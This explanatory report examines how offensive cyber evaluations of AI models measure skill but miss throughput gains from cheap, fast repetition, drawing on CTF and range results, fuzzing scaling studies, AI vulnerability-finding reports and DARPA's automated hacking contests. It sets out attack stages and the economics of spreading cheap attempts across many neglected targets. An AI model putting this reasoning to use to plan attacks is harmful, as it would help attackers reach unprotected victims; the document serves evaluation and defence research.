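# Measuring offensive cyber uplift when speed substitutes for skill

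## What do cyber evaluations measure, and what do they leave out?

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems or help a person do so. AI companies and government institutes run these tests at several points before a model's release. The companies use the results to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has committed to further safeguards. Most of the tests measure skill by giving a model tasks of rising difficulty and recording how far it gets. But a model with no special skill can also help an attacker if it is cheap and fast enough to repeat an ordinary task all day against many targets. Skill tests are not designed to measure that gain, and how much of it they miss is an open question.

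### How an attack works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Once the software's maintainers learn of a flaw, they can write a fix, though many users are slow to install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the maintainers do not yet know of it. Finding one can take months of expert research, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as reading a private file. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and someone who can do one may fail at the other.

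A serious break-in takes more than one exploit. Security teams often describe it with a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious tool (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and triggers a flaw (exploitation). They then secure a lasting foothold (installation), control the compromised machine remotely (command and control) and steal or destroy what they came for (actions on objectives). A defender who breaks the chain at any stage stops that attack. But the defender has to secure every system and entry point, because the attacker needs only one way in. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) treats this asymmetry as the basic fact of the field, and one that has historically favoured attackers.

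An agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal step by step. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command. An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, from the start until it succeeds or is cut off. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens. Companies charge by the token, so evaluators usually limit spending by giving each attempt a token budget, a cap on how many tokens the model may read and write.

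### The main kinds of test

Knowledge tests are the simplest cyber evaluations. The model answers multiple-choice or open questions about security, and its score is the share it gets right. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they are the furthest from an actual attack, because a model that can explain a flaw may not be able to exploit it.

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are self-contained hacking puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". They are easy to grade because the grader only has to check whether the model produced the string. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a suite of similar short tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them, sorted by the human experience each normally requires: 18 for people with a technical background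 but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate.

AISI also turns such results into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. The human times behind that figure are less certain than they look, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

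The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, describes other weaknesses of CTFs in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The evaluator tells the model exactly what to look for, which an attacker wouldn't be told about a real target. Developers equip their agents with different tools, so their scores are hard to compare. Solutions to many puzzles are also on the public internet, so a model may have been trained on them.

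A cyber range is a simulated network where evaluators test multi-step attacks. The score is the number of steps the agent completes, or whether it reaches the end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range doesn't test getting in. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

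By December that range was outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the agent to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models tie on success rate but differ in speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

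Some evaluators now use real products instead of simulations. The FrontierCyber benchmark, described in the testing company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, has agents attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top tier.

In expert red-teaming, security professionals probe a model for abilities that a fixed test would miss, including ones its designers didn't think of. The result is mostly a judgement, which can't be compared numerically with results for last year's model. For example, ten specialists at the security firm XBOW tried Mythos Preview and called it "a major advance", The Decoder reported.

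Controlled uplift trials give one group of people an AI model, withhold it from another, and compare their scores. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. The speed gain was not statistically significant, and the completion gains generally were not either, so the trial is weak evidence in either direction. Its design is still notable because it recorded speed as well as success.

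It was also soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent solved each of the same challenges in under an hour that spring, for less than $20 in total.

### What the headline number leaves out

Despite this variety, the publicly reported result is usually the hardest task a model solved or the share of tasks it solved under a fixed budget. These results suit the companies' thresholds, most of which depend on whether a model could help a non-expert mount a sophisticated attack or could carry one out alone. But the National Academies found no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks.

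The token budget affects how capable a model appears. AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token cap, which a real attacker has no reason to observe, understates what models can do. It keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over the years, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

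Cyber evaluations tend to leave out price entirely. AISI's comparison of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. But on the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, $1,000 buys 80 solved tasks from Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 from V4-Pro. These are list prices, and AISI warns that actual costs may vary, but no plausible correction closes a gap of about 45 to 1.

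### Capability uplift and throughput uplift

"Uplift" means what a tool adds to what a person could already do. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished two forms. Capability uplift lets an actor carry out attacks that were beyond their skill. Throughput uplift lets an actor carry out more attacks, or the same attacks faster.

Two car thieves have only ever stolen from unlocked cars. One learns to open a good lock and can now steal from cars that used to be safe from them. The other learns no new skill but gets help that lets them try a thousand door handles in a night. If one car in 200 is unlocked, they will find about five. A test that asked each thief to open the hardest lock they could would show a marked improvement in the first thief and none in the second.

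The DeepMind paper is itself a good example of how little a skill score shows about throughput. Its researchers studied more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, and they ran an early Gemini model on 50 unpublished CTFs. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale and did not enable breakthrough capabilities. Eleven puzzles out of 50 is decent evidence for the absence of a breakthrough. It is hardly evidence at all about speed and scale, which have to be looked for elsewhere, in records of misuse and in the cost of each stage of an attack. (The paper goes on to propose a score based on those costs.)

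Models have become far more skilled since then, but throughput uplift has not gone away. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they were exploiting were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

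The line between gains in speed and gains in skill can blur. If someone could find a certain flaw in six months but would never spend that long on it, a tool that finds it in an afternoon gives them something very like a new skill. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of gain require different measurements.

One attempt to put throughput into numbers comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which defines "volume uplift" as a ratio:

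$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attempts per actor with AI} \times \text{actors with AI}}{\text{attempts per actor without AI} \times \text{actors without AI}}$$

If AI doubles the number of attackers and each makes ten times as many attempts, volume uplift is 20. This ratio doesn't account for how often attempts succeed, and 20 times as many failed attempts would do little harm.

### How a skill score can mislead

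A skill score can understate the risk from a weak agent that is cheap to run. Estimating harm requires at least the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds, the cost *c* of an attempt, and the number *n* of attempts. The expected number of successes is *n* × *p*, and the cost per success, counting the failures, is *c* ÷ *p*. Suppose a strong agent succeeds half the time at $150 an attempt, and a weak one succeeds 2% of the time at $2. The strong agent costs $300 per success and the weak one $100. But an evaluator who gave the weak agent five attempts at a task would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed at all, and would reasonably dismiss it.

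The numbers are invented, and more attempts don't always help an attacker. If the agent cannot do the job at all, *p* is zero and every attempt fails. The attacker's goal also matters. A criminal who will take any victim cares about the total number of successes, but a spy who wants one ministry's files may get no use from five hundred break-ins elsewhere.

Still, common attacks may cause most of the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $49.65 billion in harm from high-volume attacks and $18 billion from elite intrusions. The split depends heavily on assumed inputs, including the increase in attack volume. The paper also assumes that AI raises the success rate of high-volume attacks, so part of the $49.65 billion reflects a gain in skill. The estimate is best read as an example of how volume could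 dominate, not as a measurement.

A skill score can also overstate risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that capability alone cannot establish risk, because practical constraints may keep attackers from using an ability often, and because some abilities do far more damage than others. A model may also do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and found and used two zero-days in the process, so contamination does not explain the improvement in this case.

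The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy with their safeguards off and no security team watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's ranges have generally not penalized setting off alerts either. This makes skilled attackers look somewhat more capable than they are, and repetitive ones much more so, because a failed attempt on an unwatched network only uses up tokens, while on a watched one it may get the intruder noticed and shut out, which lowers *p* for every later attempt. Both AISI and the RAND researchers now want active defenders in the tests, although RAND warns that such tests are much more expensive to build and that their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

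## What does fuzzing show about buying discoveries with machine time?

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it a huge number of generated inputs and recording which ones make it fail. The tool that does this, called a fuzzer, has no understanding of the program. Nearly all its inputs achieve nothing, but each takes so little machine time that one input that exposes a flaw can justify billions that don't. Companies were finding flaws this way on an enormous scale long before language models could, which makes fuzzing the oldest large example of speed replacing insight.

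The history of fuzzing only partly supports the worry about cheap, fast attackers. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in about half the time. But the machine time needed to find further flaws with that fuzzer rises very quickly.

### How a fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzers, called blackbox fuzzers, generate random inputs or randomly change valid ones, and check only for failures. A greybox fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so the search gradually gets deeper into the program. Coverage is the share of the program that the inputs have reached.

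A person still has to set up the fuzzing. Many fuzzers need a fuzz target, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. The fuzzer will never test code that no target reaches, no matter how long it runs.

After that the process needs little supervision, because a crash serves as the verifier, the automatic check of whether an attempt has succeeded. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the rate of false alarms from Google's fuzzing service near zero. But a crash proves only that the program has a bug, meaning an error of any kind. The bug may not be a vulnerability, and if it is, the attacker still needs an exploit.

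### Fuzzing at Google

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, in 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that five months later the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. If it had run at that rate for the whole five months, it would have processed about 1.5 trillion inputs for each bug it found.

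By February 2019, ClusterFuzz, the system underlying OSS-Fuzz, was running on more than 25,000 processor cores. It had found over 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and over 11,000 in some 160 open-source projects, according to Google's *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (2019). Google's OSS-Fuzz documentation lists totals of more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. Google has also said that the OSS-Fuzz installation consists of 100,000 virtual machines.

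Between 2019 and 2025, the number of open-source projects grew about sixfold and the number of bugs about four-and-a-half-fold. Much of the growth in bugs probably came from fuzzing more software, but we can't confirm this from the totals because older projects also keep adding new code with new bugs.

Fuzzing still finds vulnerabilities in code that Google has fuzzed for years. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted the vulnerabilities that a specialized fuzzer called Fuzzilli found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, it found 37 that developers later fixed.

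### What more machines buy

The best-known measurement of how fuzzing scales comes from *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), which tested two widely used greybox fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs. The tests took more than four CPU-years (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year).

Most of the programs, 263 with 58.3 million lines of code, came from OSS-Fuzz. Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer on each for six hours and repeated this four times. They discarded the projects' starting inputs because the fuzzers often stopped making progress almost at once with them. To time the discovery of vulnerabilities, they also fuzzed 25 programs that each contained at least one known vulnerability, 20 times each. They tested AFL on six more programs, mostly for 96 hours but for 90 days on one.

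The researchers estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the recorded times, rather than by running larger groups of machines. They assumed that twice the machines would generate twice the inputs per minute, so a six-hour run on one machine stands in for a 45-minute run on eight.

Under that assumption, twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. One machine needed 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash, while 512 machines would need less than a minute. The rescaling more or less guarantees this proportional speedup, which Böhme and Falk call an empirical law. It is best read as describing what perfectly coordinated machines could do.

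The researchers' other law is more informative. Each time the number of machines doubled, the fuzzers found roughly the same number of additional bugs, so each additional bug requires multiplying the number of machines. In their example, one more bug in a 24-hour search takes twice the machines. At that rate, ten more bugs take 1,024 times the machines.

This pattern fitted most of the data closely. On the programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line through the finds per doubling explained more than 97% of the variation. But 25 programs is a small sample, and much of the other evidence concerns coverage, which is easier to measure than vulnerabilities but only a rough guide to them.

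On some programs, fuzzing did even worse than the law predicts. By one measure of coverage, 64 machines testing the network analysis tool Wireshark reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. But on the program that AFL tested for 90 days, coverage suddenly started rising faster partway through, so a search that looks nearly exhausted may still reach new code.

### Why the next bug costs so much more

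Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a model that Böhme had earlier borrowed from ecology in *STADS* (2018). An ecologist who catches insects at random sees the common species first and may wait years for a rare one. In the model, each input is a catch and each bug is a species. The expected number of different bugs found is:

$$S(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* on its own is the number of bugs in the program, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that a single input triggers bug *i*. One input misses that bug with probability 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*, and all *n* inputs miss it with probability (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of finding the bug at least once, and adding up those chances over all the bugs gives the expected number of bugs found.

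A hypothetical program has three bugs. Each input has a probability of 10<sup>−3</sup> of triggering the first, 10<sup>−5</sup> of triggering the second and 10<sup>−7</sup> of triggering the third. The times below assume one machine that tries 1,000 inputs a second.

| Inputs | Chance of finding bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 | Expected finds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 10 seconds |
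| 10<sup>6</sup> | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 2.1 | 17 minutes |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.0 | 28 hours |

Finding each additional bug takes 100 times as much machine time. With 100 machines, the same three bugs would take 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. Running those 100 machines for the full 28 hours would reliably find a fourth bug only if the program had one and each input had a probability of around 10<sup>−9</sup> or higher of triggering it.

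The number of inputs needed rises this way because the probabilities are unevenly spread. If all three bugs had a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>, then 10<sup>4</sup> inputs would find 0.3 of a bug on average and 10<sup>6</sup> would find all three. Böhme and Falk acknowledge that their law fails when all bugs are equally easy to find, or when only one is left. It holds when a few bugs are very easy to find, many are very hard, and the difficulty varies over many orders of magnitude. They infer that real bugs vary this way because their simulations, which assumed such a spread, produced curves very similar to the measured ones.

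### An attacker with more machines than the defender

Böhme and Falk apply this to a hypothetical contest. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzers on the same software for a month. They estimate that with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, the attacker has at most about a 15% chance of finding a critical bug that Google missed. With 250 million, a hundred times as many as Google, the attacker finds at most five such bugs.

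The 15% looks too low. If a hundredfold increase finds five bugs and each doubling contributes equally, one doubling should find about 0.75 bugs on average. That puts the chance of finding at least one closer to even, though this is still a very poor return on 5 million machines.

Google is protected in this example because it searched first, with the same tool, and fixed what it found. Plenty of software has no defender doing this. Böhme and Falk point out that in a program nobody has fuzzed before, most of the vulnerabilities turn up with relatively little effort.

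An attacker who runs 10<sup>8</sup> inputs on a program like the three-bug example can expect to find three bugs. The same number of inputs divided equally among 100 such programs, or 10<sup>6</sup> each, should find about 210. Repetition finds far more bugs across many neglected targets than in one that somebody has already searched thoroughly. For an attacker who will take any victim, this gain is throughput uplift, and it requires no improvement in the fuzzer.

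Speed also matters when two parties are looking for the same bug. New code is likely to contain some easy bugs, and whoever has more machines will tend to find them first. Groß says Google's fuzzers usually start on new V8 code within a few hours.

### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that every input is an independent random draw with the same chance of success, as in a blackbox fuzzer. A greybox fuzzer uses the results of earlier inputs to generate later ones, so its chance of success changes over time. Böhme and Falk measured greybox fuzzers and found much the same pattern, although the formula doesn't strictly apply to them.

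In the model, coordination is also free, and every machine immediately learns of any useful input that another finds. When the researchers ran 32 greybox fuzzers that did not share their discoveries, the group scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers. Real costs are therefore likely to be higher than the law predicts.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that the fuzzer never improves. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for their reactions, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better ways of generating inputs and using feedback can cut the machine time needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. In the formula, a better fuzzer has a higher *p<sub>i</sub>*. Raising the chance of triggering the rarest of the three bugs from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> helps find that bug as much as using 100 times as many machines.

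*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) compares how quickly different searchers run dry. It models the rate of discovery as falling with time according to a power law, where a larger exponent means a faster fall. Simple blackbox fuzzing had exponents between 2 and 4 in past experiments. For the crowd of people who submitted flaws to a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting them, the exponent was about 0.4. On those figures, doubling the time spent searching cuts the fuzzer's rate of discovery by at least 75% and the crowd's by only about 24%. (Böhme and Falk's law corresponds to an exponent of 1.)

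A crowd contains many different searchers, which may be why it keeps finding new vulnerabilities for so much longer. The paper concludes that extra computing power is worth buying only while the machine is "creative" enough to keep finding new vulnerabilities at a rate that justifies the expense. In 2022, it was reasonable to doubt that machines would be that creative.

### A better searcher changes the curve

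People have long found bugs that fuzzers miss. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one of the company's security researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024 in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for years. The researcher warns that raising coverage is often not enough, since a fuzzer can run a line of code many times without creating the conditions that make it fail.

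Language models first helped by letting fuzzers test more code. Google (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found using fuzz targets written or improved by AI, including one in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet depends on. The fuzzers still tried inputs at random. But where a new target reached code that no earlier target had, fuzzers could find bugs that they could never have found by running the earlier targets on more machines.

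In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger change. They gave the company's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, access to open-source code and ordinary analysis tools, with no special instructions on how to use them. The model found more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Some were in projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of processor time, and some had gone unnoticed for decades. The model could run a fuzzer, but it could also read the code and work out which input would break it.

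That is strong evidence that a different kind of search can find bugs that years of fuzzing missed. But the post, published the day Anthropic released the model, gives neither the computing bill nor the number of failed attempts. The researchers also didn't run a fuzzer on the same code with the same budget, so their 500 vulnerabilities don't show how much machine time intelligence can replace.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148.

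With the same searcher, the second search should have found fewer bugs than the first unless Mozilla put far more effort into it. Effort may well have differed between the two searches, and Anthropic doesn't report it, so the newer model may not explain the whole increase. Still, if Böhme and Falk are even roughly right, a tenfold rise two versions later is very hard to get from extra machine time alone.

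Chrome, which Google has fuzzed for well over a decade, shows a similar jump. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases in 2026, more than in the previous 23 releases combined.

None of this refutes Böhme and Falk, whose law describes a searcher that stays the same. A better model changes the relation between machine time and bugs found, because many bugs that used to be nearly impossible to find become easy. Once it has found those, it may well meet diminishing returns of its own. AISI observed that agents keep improving with larger token budgets, but this doesn't show how much computing an agent needs to find the next flaw in software it has already searched.

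### Fuzzers and AI on the same code

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Groß, who works at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. Groß compared Fuzzilli with Big Sleep, an AI system that reviews new V8 code once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Which of the two did better depends on the measure used.

| V8, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
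|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities after removing duplicates and reports that led to no fix | 37 | 45 |

Only 25% of the specific bugs reported overlapped. Groß thought this method would understate the true overlap, and dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%. Even at that figure, a large share of the bugs were found by only one of the two tools. In the formula, each tool has its own *p<sub>i</sub>* for every bug, and a bug that one tool would almost never find may be easy for the other.

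The result comes from one program and one very specialized fuzzer, so the balance could be quite different elsewhere. Groß declined to compare cost per bug, because Google had put some effort into making its fuzzing system efficient and had not yet done the same for Big Sleep. That comparison would have been the most useful measure of what speed is worth. Kilian and Ingram say that continuously scanning large codebases with frontier models is too expensive for most projects to fund on their own, which is one reason Google still recommends fuzzing.

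### How many of the AI finds are real?

A crash automatically confirms a fuzzer's discovery. An AI agent can report subtler flaws that no simple check will confirm, as well as flaws that don't exist. Carlini and colleagues limited this problem by concentrating on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, because standard tools detect such errors. People then validated the remaining reports.

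Validation has since fallen far behind discovery. As of November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities found by its Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. The firms looked first at the findings that seemed most serious, so a smaller share of the unreviewed majority may be valid.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, seem to have reached the opposite verdict. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent them reports of 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that they confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong.

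The gap between 94% and 11% comes mostly from what each group counted. Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. By a similar standard the curl reports did nearly as well, since 41 of the 45 (91%) described a real problem. Stenberg rates the reports as high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities, and adds that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as one. A count of AI-found vulnerabilities can therefore greatly overstate the danger even when almost all the bugs are real.

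The backlog still matters for security. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629. It will have missed some fixes, and others were in progress, but thousands of the flaws were probably still open. Böhme and Falk found that finding known bugs again takes less machine time than finding new ones, and Groß's overlap figures suggest that even a quite different tool will often find the same bugs. An attacker with a similar model would only need to repeat part of the defenders' search before the fixes are in place.

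## What did the automated hacking contests show?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two contests for machines that find and fix software flaws without human help. The first ended in 2016, years before language models could do such work. The second ended in 2025, and its entrants relied heavily on language models. DARPA published what the second contest's final cost to run, so we can calculate a price per flaw, which Groß's comparison of fuzzers and AI did not provide. The price ranges from $152 to about $20,000, depending on what one counts.

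### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, which had a budget of $55 million according to Communications of the ACM. In the 2015 qualifying round, each team's system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs that the organisers had deliberately written with flaws. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes the security company's entry, which found flaws in 65 of the programs and rewrote 94 to remove them. The entry came ninth, and only the top seven advanced.

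The final took place in Las Vegas in August 2016. Each of the seven systems had to defend its own copies of a set of programs while attacking its rivals' copies. Nobody had analysed the programs before, and they ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest. In each round, a system's score for each program was:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

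Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program worked properly. Security was 2 if no rival had broken the program and 1 if one had. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2 and rewarded breaking the rivals' copies. A system could therefore earn at most 400 points per program. A system that did nothing would keep its programs running perfectly and earn 200 points for each program that no rival broke and 100 for each of the others.

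fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used DARPA's data to add up what such an idle system would have scored. The answer was 258,500 points, enough for third place. The winner, a system called Mayhem from the company ForAllSecure, scored 270,042. The system that actually came third, Mechanical Phish, scored 254,452, even though its makers, Shellphish, report that it carried out more successful exploits than any other. The idle total may be a little high, because some exploits that failed against patched programs might have worked against untouched ones.

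Mayhem was itself idle for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds, after falling behind in receiving data. By fuzyll's figures, its whole lead over the imaginary idle system came from the first 30 rounds. The final proved that a machine could find, exploit and patch flaws in simple programs by itself, but the ranking is weak evidence of which machine was best at attacking.

### Mayhem against human teams

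DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the final, invited Mayhem to play in its capture-the-flag tournament against some of the world's best human teams. DARPA (2016) quotes the programme's manager, Mike Walker, as predicting that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking".

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the tournament, gives Mayhem's corrected score as 72,047, against 113,555 for the winning team, PPP. But the fourteenth-place team was less than 2% ahead of Mayhem, which had overtaken human teams many times during the game.

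Contestants gave their own explanations on *The Hacker Mind Podcast* (Vamosi), which ForAllSecure produces. PPP's captain recalled that the machines' contest had around 100 programs, mostly of easy to medium difficulty, while the human tournament had a dozen or fewer, all very hard. A machine's ability to work on a hundred programs at once helps little when there are only a dozen.

A technical fault also reversed the sender and receiver in the tournament's record of network traffic. The human teams spotted this and swapped them back. Mayhem couldn't interpret the data, and one of ForAllSecure's founders spent much of a night fixing it by hand, which the organisers allowed. Mayhem's score therefore partly reflects human work, and would probably have been higher without the fault.

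Mayhem showed skill as well as speed. PPP's players had found a flaw they thought would be very annoying to exploit, and while one of them was still working on it, Mayhem attacked them with a working exploit for it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, began in 2023 and used real open-source software written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the software and made most of them new, though modelled on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not just reproduce answers from its training data.

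The semifinal, in August 2024, used five projects, including the Linux kernel. According to DARPA (2024), the systems together found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and also found one real bug, in the database software SQLite3. The seven best teams each received $2 million to improve their systems over the following year.

The final was much larger. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough account, based on the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Several of these researchers belonged to competing teams, including the winner. The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Of the 48 scored challenges, 16 required a system to search a whole project and 32 required it to examine a particular change to the code.

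Teams could score in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input proving that a flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a code-scanning tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that correctly links the findings about one flaw | up to 7, or a loss of up to 7 if wrong |

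Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy, but the penalty was mild. A team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its points there. Resubmitting a correct proof did not count as inaccurate.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 distinct planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average time to submit a patch was 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung, won with 393 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.

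Some sources give DARPA's result as 77% of planted flaws found, and others as 86%. Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list 70 planted flaws, of which 54, or 77%, were found. DARPA later reviewed its count and corrected the total to 63, which raises the share found to 86%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, so 86% is the figure to use.

The same correction raised the share of all planted flaws that teams patched from 61% to 68%. DARPA's statement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified. Teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

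In the semifinal, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws. The software, the rules and the budgets had all changed by the time the figure reached 86%, so the rise can't be attributed to a year's progress in AI alone.

### What did a flaw cost?

Carney puts total spending in the final at about $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest on computing. The cost per successful task was about $152, and DARPA compares this favourably with bug bounties, which can range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

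A "successful task" here means any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle. At $152 each, $359,000 pays for about 2,360 of them. But that money yielded only 72 distinct flaws, 54 planted and 18 real, at a cost of about $5,000 per flaw.

| What is counted | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, as DARPA counts them | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions, leaving out duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
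| Distinct flaws found, planted or real | 72 | about $5,000 |
| Real flaws found | 18 | about $20,000 |

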